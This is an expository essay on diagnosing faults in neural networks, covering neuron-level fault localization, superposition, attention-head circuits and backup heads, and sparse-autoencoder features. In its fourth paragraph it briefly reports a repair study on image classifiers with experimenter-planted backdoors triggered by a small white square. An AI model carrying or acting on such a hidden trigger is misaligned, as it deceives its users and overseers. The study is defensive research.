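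Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, object that DeepFault examines neurons one at a time even though faults spread along connections. Their method traces the score for the network's answer backwards, dividing it at each layer among the neurons in proportion to what they contributed. In each layer it keeps the smallest group of neurons that accounts for more than 70% of the score, calculates suspiciousness only for these, and links the most suspicious ones in successive layers into a path. Hashemifar and colleagues tested a path by altering images to activate its neurons one layer after another.

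The reported fault detection rate is 96.75%, against 89.90% for DeepFault. The rate again depends on altered images that the network gets wrong. A variant that chose neurons in the same way, but altered the images without going layer by layer, reached only 60.61%. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from how the method alters images, and less from which neurons it selects. The full method also changed the digit images about 1.4 to 2.2 times as much as DeepFault. The two methods picked many of the same neurons in the simpler, fully connected networks but far fewer in the convolutional ones. Without a known fault, there was no way to tell which method had chosen correctly.

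Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, replaced correlation with intervention. Their tool, CARE, treats the neurons as nodes in a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of the variables before it. Given a measure y of bad behaviour, it calculates

E[y | do(h = β)],

the average of y over many inputs when neuron h is forced to the value β. It then takes the 10% of neurons with the largest effects and searches for small changes to their weights that reduce the bad behaviour without harming accuracy.

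Sun and colleagues tested CARE on nine networks. Three predicted things about people, such as income or credit risk, and treated groups unequally. Three were image classifiers in which the experimenters had planted a backdoor, so that a small white square in the corner of an image triggered a chosen answer. The other three advised aircraft on avoiding collisions and broke safety rules. CARE cut the backdoors' success rate from over 98% to under 1%.

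Across all the tasks, CARE reduced the bad behaviour by 80.8% on average, while the same repair on randomly chosen neurons reduced it by 47.6% (or 44.5%, averaging the twelve results listed in the paper). The gap varied greatly between tasks. Repairing random neurons removed only about 6% of the backdoors' success rate, compared with 99.5% for CARE. But for unequal treatment, random neurons gave a larger average improvement, 74% against 62%, although they damaged accuracy more, by 19 percentage points in the worst case.

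The backdoor result is good evidence that some faults are concentrated in neurons that a method can find. For unequal treatment, changing almost any neurons could repair the fault, and choosing them well mainly protected the network's other abilities. A successful repair does not show that the repaired part was at fault. If a bathroom scale reads a kilogram heavy, adjusting the dial will correct the reading, whatever is wrong inside.

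All three methods apply the norm to the network's answers and treat a neuron as faulty because it accompanies or influences bad answers. Eniser and colleagues see limited value in naming a single defective neuron, since each answer combines the effects of many. A more basic argument against using neurons as components starts with the choice of coordinates.

### Rotating the residual stream

Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" broadly enough to include the coordinates of the residual stream. These coordinates are arbitrary in that one can change them all without changing what the network does.

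Let R be a rotation matrix, so that RᵀR is the identity. Take every matrix W_out that writes to the stream, including the embedding, and replace it with R W_out. Take every matrix W_in that reads from the stream, including the one that produces the logits, and replace it with W_in Rᵀ. The stream vector is now Rx instead of x, but a layer that reads it gets

(W_in Rᵀ)(Rx) = W_in (RᵀR) x = W_in x,

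exactly as before. All the queries, keys, values, MLP neurons and logits keep their old values. The rescaling before each layer does not prevent this. In Llama models, for example, it divides the vector by a quantity that depends only on its length, which a rotation leaves unchanged, and the neighbouring weights can absorb the fixed factor that follows for each coordinate.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about word embeddings, using any invertible matrix M and its inverse. The paper says that word embeddings and the residual stream have no privileged basis, because nothing in the architecture distinguishes their coordinate directions from any others.

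An invented example shows how this affects a diagnosis. A network has a two-dimensional stream and records "the text is French" as (1, 0) and "the noun is plural" as (0, 1). It reads a French sentence with a singular noun and fails to register the French, so the stream contains (0, 0) instead of (1, 0). Only coordinate 1 is wrong, so there is one abnormal component. If we rotate the stream by 45 degrees, French becomes (0.71, 0.71). The same failure still produces (0, 0), but now both coordinates are wrong, so there are two abnormal components. Yet the original and rotated networks give the same answer to every input and make this mistake for the same reason. Since the number of faults depends on an arbitrary choice of axes, it makes no sense to prefer the diagnosis with fewer faults, as people do with the adder.

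### What the nonlinearity fixes

By contrast, the neighbouring weights cannot absorb a rotation of the hidden vector inside an MLP, because the nonlinear function between them acts on each entry separately. For example, ReLU turns the hidden vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

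One can still reorder the neurons, or double a ReLU neuron's value and halve its outgoing weights, without changing what the network computes. But neither change mixes one neuron with another. MLP neurons therefore form a privileged basis, a coordinate system that the architecture singles out. Elhage and colleagues generally reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates in such a basis, because it only makes sense to ask what a coordinate means if something distinguishes it from other directions.

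A privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons during training, but doesn't guarantee that they will. Elhage and colleagues mention InceptionV1, an image classifier whose early layers contain many neurons that clearly respond to one thing, such as a curve at a certain angle. They write that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are instead polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties of the input.

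Some experiments cited in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that how selectively a unit responds is a poor guide to how much the network's performance depends on it. Others found units with a clear meaning whose manipulation did affect the network's behaviour. The paper concludes that researchers should treat any choice of unit as a hypothesis to test.

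### More features than neurons

One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. It does this by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles to one another. Elhage and colleagues built small networks to show that this can happen. The input x is an artificial list of feature values, most of which are zero on any one occasion. The network compresses the list into fewer numbers and then tries to recover it:

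h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction in which the network represents feature i. Training penalizes errors in the recovered list, with larger penalties for features that the experimenters labeled important.

If we leave out the constant b and the ReLU, the recovered value of feature i is

x_i |W_i|² + Σ x_j (W_i · W_j), summed over all j other than i.

The sum is interference from other features. It is zero if the feature directions are orthogonal, but an n-dimensional space has at most n orthogonal directions. It is also zero when the other features are zero, and ReLU can remove any remaining negative interference. Features that are rarely active together can therefore share dimensions with little interference.

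When a network had five features to store in two dimensions, how it stored them depended on sparsity, the share of the time that a feature is zero. When the features were usually active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Whether a feature goes into superposition changes abruptly with the conditions, which Elhage and colleagues compare to a phase change in physics. They also found that networks could perform simple calculations, such as taking an absolute value, on features in superposition.

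The number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a layer with thousands of neurons could in principle represent many more features than it has neurons. Each neuron's axis would then be close to many feature directions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, explains that the architecture determines the axes while training determines the feature directions, and the two need not match. It adds that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, whereas frequent ones may need cleaner directions. If so, diagnosing a network by its neurons should work best for common properties of the input and worst for unusual ones.

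Elhage and colleagues suggest thinking of a network with superposition as a noisy simulation of a larger, sparser network in which every feature has its own neuron. Their working definition of a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. On this view, the right components are the neurons of the imagined larger network rather than those of the network we have.

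It is less certain how far this applies to real language models. Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and a survey four years later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents superposition as a hypothesis. Superposition may also vary within a single model. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes experiments in which early layers held many features in superposition, while middle layers included neurons dedicated to single high-level features.

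### Three features on two neurons

The smallest interesting case of superposition has three features and two neurons. Give the features these directions, 120 degrees apart:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

The neurons here can take negative values, as they can in Llama's MLPs. To read a feature, the next layer takes the dot product of its direction with the two neuron values and applies ReLU. When one feature is active with value 1, its readout is 1. The other two dot products are −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0, so the next layer reads all three values correctly. Suppose we now ablate neuron 1 by setting it to zero.

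| Active feature | Neuron values | Readouts 1, 2, 3 | Readouts after ablating neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.75 |

The ablation erases feature 1 and weakens the other two by a quarter, because all three feature directions have a component along neuron 1's axis.

In Reiter's terms, let the components be the two neurons, and assume that the readouts themselves work. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the feature values, a normal neuron 1 outputs x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃, and a normal neuron 2 outputs 0.87x₂ − 0.87x₃. Readout 1 depends only on neuron 1, so if that readout is wrong, {neuron 1} is a conflict set. Readouts 2 and 3 depend on both neurons, so an error in either gives the conflict set {neuron 1, neuron 2}. Neuron 1 is a suspect whichever readout is wrong, so naming it gives very little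 information about what went wrong.

The diagnosis can also be ambiguous. If feature 2 is active and its readout is 0.75, neuron 1 may be stuck at 0, or neuron 2 may be giving 0.58 instead of 0.87. Both faults produce the same three readouts. In a real network we could check the neurons to see which is at fault. If it were neuron 1, it would read 0 instead of −0.5. But we know it should read −0.5 only because we already know the three features and their directions. The correct value for a neuron in superposition depends on the features, and someone who knows the features could use them as the components instead.

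Interference creates errors even when no neuron is faulty, so a diagnosis that can only name neurons cannot identify their cause. If features 1 and 2 are both active, the neurons hold (0.5, 0.87) and the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Both active features are read at half strength, although each neuron's output is correct. Similarly, the two slow logic gates pass every test separately but fail when used together.

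Unlike the example, a real layer has thousands of neurons and possibly many more features. If each feature involves many neurons and each neuron many features, the conflict sets become large and overlap heavily. How serious this is depends on how many neurons a given behaviour uses, which we can measure.

### Can training make coordinates meaningful?

The rotation argument shows that a rotated copy of a trained network would behave identically, but not that training is equally likely to produce every rotated version. Most language models are trained with optimizers such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. This treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions, so training could produce structure aligned with the axes of the residual stream even though the architecture gives those axes no special role.

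Training can also favour the axes by design. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. Rotating the residual stream of such a model would make many of the zero weights nonzero, so the constraint rules out most rotations. When the researchers cut these models down to the parts needed for simple tasks, the remaining parts often included neurons and single coordinates of the residual stream that corresponded to natural concepts.

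This answers the rotation argument for models trained this way. But making the weights sparser also reduced what the models could do, and someone diagnosing an existing model cannot choose how it was trained.

### Circuits of a few hundred neurons

Researchers usually considered neurons too fine a unit for analysing ordinary language models. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, write that an interpretable feature is typically a combination of extremely many neurons, so tracing a behaviour through neurons can produce circuits too large to study. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this view on Llama 3.1 8B and reached a different conclusion.

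Their main task was subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They estimated how much each unit contributed to this preference, kept the highest-scoring units and ablated the rest by setting them to their average values. If the circuit were perfect, ablating everything else would preserve the whole preference, and ablating the circuit itself would remove it. For each of four sentence patterns, they selected a circuit using 300 pairs of sentences and tested it on 40 other pairs.

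The result depended on what Arora and colleagues counted as a neuron. Circuits made of MLP activations, the hidden values just after the nonlinearity, were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the MLP's output coordinates. Neurons had done badly in earlier comparisons, which used the output coordinates. The rotation argument predicts this difference, and Arora and colleagues suggest it arises because the hidden values form a privileged basis and the output coordinates do not.

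Estimating each neuron's contribution differently improved the results further. The standard method averages gradients over several steps between two inputs. The alternative replaces each nonlinear operation with a linear one that matches it on the given input, and needs only one backward pass through the network. It gave a nearly perfect circuit with about 200 neurons, which was about as compact as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. Many researchers had adopted those features because they thought neurons were unsuitable.

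So a single behaviour can depend on a small share of the model's neurons, and a diagnosis of that behaviour can start from a short list. But this does not show that the neurons are monosemantic. The same neuron could appear in the circuits for agreement and fifty other behaviours, even if each circuit is small. Neuron 1 in the three-feature example was a problem because it served every feature, and we cannot detect this kind of sharing by counting the neurons in one circuit. We would have to compare the circuits for many behaviours and measure how much they overlap.

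In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues studied what the neurons in a circuit do. They gave the chat version of the model questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which it might answer by going from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They found 257 neurons with high scores for this question, hand-picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed especially meaningful, and sorted those into six groups with names such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

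Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, and the changes matched the groups' names. For example, when the experimenters suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. Changing the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state for most of a set of 50 similar questions.

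That neuron is a good candidate for a component with a norm, since we can say what it should do on these questions. The norm may not hold on other kinds of text, just as the rule for the office light switch fails when there are two switches in series. Other neurons on the list have looser labels. One neuron in the "Dallas" group is described as "primarily Houston", and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". It would be odd to call the second neuron abnormal because it was active when the answer was not Austin.

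For most of the circuit, then, the unit with a clear function is the group. If the model had answered "Sacramento", the "Texas" group might have failed, but a low value on one neuron in that group would be weak evidence by itself. The researchers in this experiment already had an algorithm in mind and formed the groups by selecting neurons whose descriptions fitted it. Arora and colleagues note that circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that the field needs principled ways of grouping them.

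## Attention heads: units with clear boundaries that compensate for one another

A transformer has far fewer attention heads than neurons. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all, so a researcher can test each one separately.

A head also looks more like a part that somebody designed. Two matrices specify what it does. The query-key matrix, W_QK, determines where the head reads. It gives each pair of positions t and s a score, x_tᵀ W_QK x_s, which the head turns into an attention weight A_ts. A head "attends to" a position when it gives that position a large weight. The output-value matrix, W_OV, determines what the head adds to the residual stream at position t:

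h_t = Σ A_ts W_OV x_s, summed over all positions s up to t.

A head therefore has defined inputs and a defined output, and it follows the same rule as every other head. The rotation argument does not undermine heads as units, because rotating a head's small internal space leaves both matrices unchanged and rotating the residual stream does not change the list of heads.

The boundaries between heads are less sharp in most newer models, which use grouped-query attention. Several heads have their own queries but share one set of keys and values (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *HydraHead*), so a fault in the shared part would affect every head in the group. Heads in the same layer can still differ greatly in what they contribute. On a long retrieval task, Tan and colleagues found that a few heads made most of the layer's contribution while many others were nearly inactive.

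The matrices don't say what a head is for, so they provide no norm. Researchers have to work that out from the head's behaviour.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known attempt is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small continues a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, and the average difference across all of them was 3.56.

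Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to find the heads responsible. They ran the model on one of these sentences and on a matching sentence with three unrelated names. Then they replaced a head's output in the first run with its output from the second, but only along chosen routes, such as the one from the head to the logits that bypasses all other heads. If the logit difference fell, the head had contributed along that route.

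They started at the logits and worked backwards. Three heads directly raised the logit of the right name. These heads attended mostly to "Mary", and tests of their output-value matrices showed that they copy whatever name they attend to. They then looked for the earlier heads that influenced the queries of these three, and for the heads that influenced those earlier heads. The result was a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes.

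| Class | What its heads do |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Copy information about each token to the position after it |
| Duplicate token | Detect that a name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | Detect the same repetition using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name mover | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
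| Negative name mover | Write against the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Copy the name when the name movers are knocked out |

These descriptions can serve as norms. A name mover that attends to "John" in the example is abnormal, just as an AND gate is abnormal if it outputs 1 when one input is 0. But a wrong answer need not mean that any head is abnormal. Wang and colleagues repeated the other name as well, by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. The model then preferred "John" about 23% of the time. Even if every head does its described job, both names count as repeated, so no name is left to copy. The fault is therefore most likely in the algorithm, although Wang and colleagues say they do not fully understand what happens in these sentences.

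The list of heads also leaves out components that the model needs for the task. The circuit keeps 87% of the logit difference when the other heads are knocked out, but this test leaves the MLPs in place. The model can't do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are knocked out.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues then knocked out all three name movers at once by replacing their outputs with averages. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads now copied the name to the output. In the intact model, four of the eight had behaved much like weaker name movers, two had attended equally to both names, and two had copied the repeated name.

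In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and measured how much the backup heads compensated. Removing the name movers reduced the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Some of the compensation comes from the negative name movers, two heads that lower the score of the name the model is about to predict. When the name movers are removed, the model predicts that name less strongly, so the negative name movers lower its score less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation to these two heads.

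Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups were caused by dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot explain every case. They tested a seven-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, on 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one often contributed more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of what the ablation had removed.

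### What an ablation measures

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers on a narrow set of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on general text, using up to a million tokens per model. They compared two quantities. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token, and the total effect of an ablation is the change in that logit once all the later parts have responded. The difference is the self-repair:

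self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. An ablation therefore measures the loss of the head plus the rest of the network's response to that loss. Treating the 0.2 as the head's contribution underestimates it by more than half.

Many heads in the later layers of several models, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, showed self-repair on the tokens where they contributed most. The amount of self-repair varied widely between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

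Part of the repair comes from layer normalization rather than from other heads or neurons. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream vector, so layer normalization divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this recovers around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they call the figure rough. Repair also occurs when ablation removes what they call erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

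Ablation can also make a component look more necessary than it is. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a brain region disrupted singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recovered their song. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits that could work without the region.

### Do the other parts change their behaviour?

Heads fail to be separable only if removing one changes the rule that another follows. In self-repair, removing one head changes what others do, but they may still be following the same rules. Similarly, a gate in the full adder changes its output when an earlier gate fails because it is applying the same rule to a different input.

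Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the rule stays the same. They studied four models of seven to nine billion parameters that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. The experimenters set this signal to a chosen strength λ, where 1 is its natural value, −1 is its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much a later unit r contributed to the correct verdict, and found that its contribution E followed roughly a straight line:

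E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

The slope γ_r is fixed, so the same rule determines the unit's contribution with or without the signal. If own_r is 1 and γ_r is −1, the unit contributes nothing in the intact model and 1 when the signal is gone, which makes it look like a dormant backup that has switched on.

Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the results at intermediate strengths fairly well. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the method could reach followed the line, all with negative slopes. These results are good evidence against a special repair mechanism in these cases, but the main experiments cover only one task, and the line holds only for λ between −1 and 1. The units were also chosen because their weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity.

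The same framework shows why setting an activation to zero may not remove its signal. Suppose a neuron's value is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the paired false statement, so 2 is neutral. Setting it to 0 on the true statement gives a stronger "false" signal than the false statement does. Setting it to 0 on the false statement strengthens the correct signal.

On this account, heads are separable, but short labels for them are often incomplete. "Does not normally copy the name" is a poor norm for a backup head, because it would class the head as abnormal whenever a name mover failed and the head copied the name instead. A better norm would include how the head responds to the name movers' output.

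### One head, several jobs

Heads share a mathematical law, but a norm for a head's behavior must also specify its job. Many heads seem to have more than one job, much like polysemantic neurons. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a head that promotes the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday", and on other inputs promotes the acronym of words in the text. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports heads in three recent models that serve several grammatical relations. A head's job can also differ between circuits. Induction heads elsewhere help to predict a repeated sequence, but in Wang and colleagues' circuit their output marks the position of the repeated name.

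*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) estimates how common this is. The researchers inspected the ten learned features most closely associated with each head in GPT-2 small, and found only 14 heads whose ten features were all closely related. This suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two jobs, although a person judged what counted as related, and the features may be misleading.

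It is unclear whether the problem gets worse in larger models. A review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), says it does. But *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) found the opposite trend when it tested heads' weights for 20 relations in four categories. Of the heads it could classify, 38% in GPT-2 xl had relations from more than one category, compared with 11% in Llama 3.1 70B. The method would miss any job outside those 20 relations, so 11% is best read as a lower bound.

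A head with two jobs can still be a component if its description includes when each job applies. Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a standard record for components, which they call a Manifestation Unit. It has typed fields for the component's name, associated concepts, statistical relations to other components, numerical measurements and ways to intervene on it. Records for heads have a sixth field for attention measures, such as how strongly the head copies tokens.

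Researchers filled in records for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and searched them with questions in ordinary language. One search, using only the concept and relation fields, returned 30 heads, including five of the seven on a reference list of name movers. Across eight wordings of the question, searches of those two fields found an average of 41% of the list, 1.75 times the share expected from random choice. Searching all six fields gave worse results.

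The concepts had to come from what researchers already knew. Chouman and colleagues recovered three of 16 reference heads when they described heads by parts of speech and syntax, and 13 when they used functions known from earlier circuit research, such as attending to the indirect object. They also acknowledge that a record built around a head's top concept is inadequate for a head with several functions. The records have no field for what a head should output on a given input, so researchers can use them to help find a suspect head but not to show that it is abnormal.

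### Diagnosing a system with spares

Engineers often build spare parts into machines, and Reiter's theory doesn't exclude them. Redundancy therefore doesn't rule out diagnosis, but the system description has to include it.

A simplified version of the indirect-object circuit shows the difference. It treats the S-inhibition heads (S), the name movers (N) and the backups (B) as one component each. It assumes that N and B both depend on S, that either can produce the right answer without the other, and that everything else works. In this example, the model gives the wrong name.

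| | Backups left out | Backups included |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is right if | S and N are normal | S is normal, and N or B is normal |
| Minimal conflict sets | {S, N} | {S, N} and {S, B} |
| Diagnoses | {S}, {N} | {S}, {N, B} |

If there were no backups, a fault in the name movers would explain the wrong answer as well as a fault in the S-inhibition heads. Because there are backups, a fault in the name movers alone can't explain it, so {S} is the only single-fault diagnosis.

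If the name movers fail and the backups work, the model still gives the right answer. Because that answer matches what was expected, the diagnosis identifies no faulty component, and the fault stays hidden until the backups also fail. A researcher can still find it by examining the name movers' own output, if there is a standard for what that output should be.

Gong and colleagues prove that studying the intact model one head at a time may not identify backup heads, because a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a head that does nothing useful. Their method therefore measures the effect of ablating each head with the name movers present and again with them removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. It ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model. When they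 instead used other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, which is worse than chance.

So the method can describe redundancy only for a failure that the researcher specifies in advance. The three name movers are one of 487,344 possible sets of three heads in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues could not test every combination even within their own circuit. They searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, and for some sets the gap was as large as 87% of the original logit difference. Their description of the circuit, even with the backup heads included, had left out much of the model's redundancy.

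## Sparse-autoencoder features as components

Features could replace neurons as components, but in a real network nobody knows their directions beforehand. To find these directions, researchers train a second, much simpler model, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the network's activations.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A researcher picks one place in the network, such as the residual stream at layer 8, runs the network on a large body of text and collects the activation vector x at each token. The SAE learns to rewrite each x as a sum of a few directions from a long list. It does this in two steps:

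f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder first produces f, which has one number for each latent. The nonlinear function σ allows no negative values and sets most of the numbers to zero. The decoder has one direction for each latent. It multiplies each direction by the latent's value, then adds the results and a constant vector to get the reconstruction x̂.

The researcher chooses the number of latents, called the dictionary size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2 small, with dictionary sizes ranging from 768 to 98,304.

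Training minimizes a loss with two main terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes using many latents, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the original design, S(f) is the sum of the latents' values, known as an L1 penalty. The SAE could lower this penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every value and doubling the length of every decoder direction, so training holds the decoder directions at length one. The L1 penalty also shrinks values that ought to be large, so newer designs control sparsity differently. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents for each activation and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the same limit on average over a batch, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. In the GPT-2 SAEs, about 40 latents are active on an average token, whatever the dictionary size.

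In the earlier example of three features on two neurons, an ideal SAE would have three latents, one per feature, and its encoder and decoder would both use the feature directions. When feature 2 is active, the neurons hold (−0.5, 0.87), the encoder returns (0, 1, 0), and the decoder reconstructs (−0.5, 0.87). Unlike ablating a neuron, removing latent 2 would then erase only feature 2.

Training leaves latents unlabeled, so researchers label each one by looking at the texts that activate it most. They usually have language models do this. One model reads the texts and writes a short explanation, and another uses the explanation to predict which other texts will activate the latent. The label gets a score between 0 and 1 based on how well the second model predicts. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports an average score of 0.72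 for SAEs with about 32,000 latents.

Many researchers hoped that SAEs would produce a full inventory of a network's features, which they could use to check claims such as "this model will never lie". Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). A canonical dictionary would be almost as good a list of components as the adder's five gates, and each feature's label would supply a norm for it.

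### Training the same SAE twice

Any single SAE supplies a finite list of latents before a diagnosis begins, which is all that Reiter's definition asks for. But a second SAE may supply a different list. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. They then paired the latents of two SAEs so as to make the pairs as similar as possible on average. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same counterpart. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

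Only about 30% of the latents were shared between SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B. The figure was 42% for SAEs with 32,000 latents trained on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model. Even when Paulo and Belrose compared nine of these smaller SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

Some of the unshared latents have clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. Its counterpart in the second SAE had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. If the network mishandled such citations, a researcher using the first SAE might trace the fault to this latent, but the second SAE has no equivalent.

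In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a similar decoder direction. About 52% of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The smaller model and dictionary probably explain much of the difference from the Llama result, since Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between SAEs with small models and small dictionaries.

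Removing unstable latents did less damage to the reconstruction and to the network's next-token predictions than removing stable ones. This held even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents, to allow for how rarely they are active. Labels for unstable latents more often mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

The individual directions changed from run to run, but together they occupied much the same subspace. One explanation is that several of the network's features lie close to a common plane or other low-dimensional region. Many sets of directions then describe that region about equally well, and the seed determines which set the SAE learns. This is the rotation problem, confined to part of the space. Gerasimov and colleagues showed that this can happen, using artificial activations built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with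 20 of the features in a shared plane. Their SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but latents for those 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. They note that unstable latents in real models may have other causes too.

Struss's definition of a behavioral constituent would allow the shared subspace to be a component in its own right, but the component would be very large. The unstable directions in GPT-2 spread over roughly 60% of the stream's 768 dimensions and the stable ones over about 80%, so the two regions must overlap. Locating a fault in a region of some 450 dimensions, many of them shared with other components, doesn't narrow the search much.

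Stability is more useful as a check on individual latents. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, but the automatic labels could still score highly. A latent that keeps reappearing is therefore better evidence of structure in the network than one with a plausible label.

Researchers can also make the list more repeatable. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that high consistency is achievable, and report 0.80 for TopK SAEs on a measure of the average similarity between matched latents. That is compatible with the lower counts above, because many latents can match poorly even when the average is 0.80. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, the older design with an L1 penalty had 81% stable latents and almost no unstable ones, but its reconstructions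 captured 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. They also pooled latents from several TopK runs, kept the most reproducible and trained the resulting dictionary a little further. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE, but building it requires training several SAEs.

### Bigger dictionaries and the "Einstein" latent

A repeatable list of features could still omit some or lump several together. Leask and colleagues tested for omissions with a procedure they call SAE stitching, which moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. In one comparison, they used GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents and, for each latent in the larger SAE, looked for the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one.

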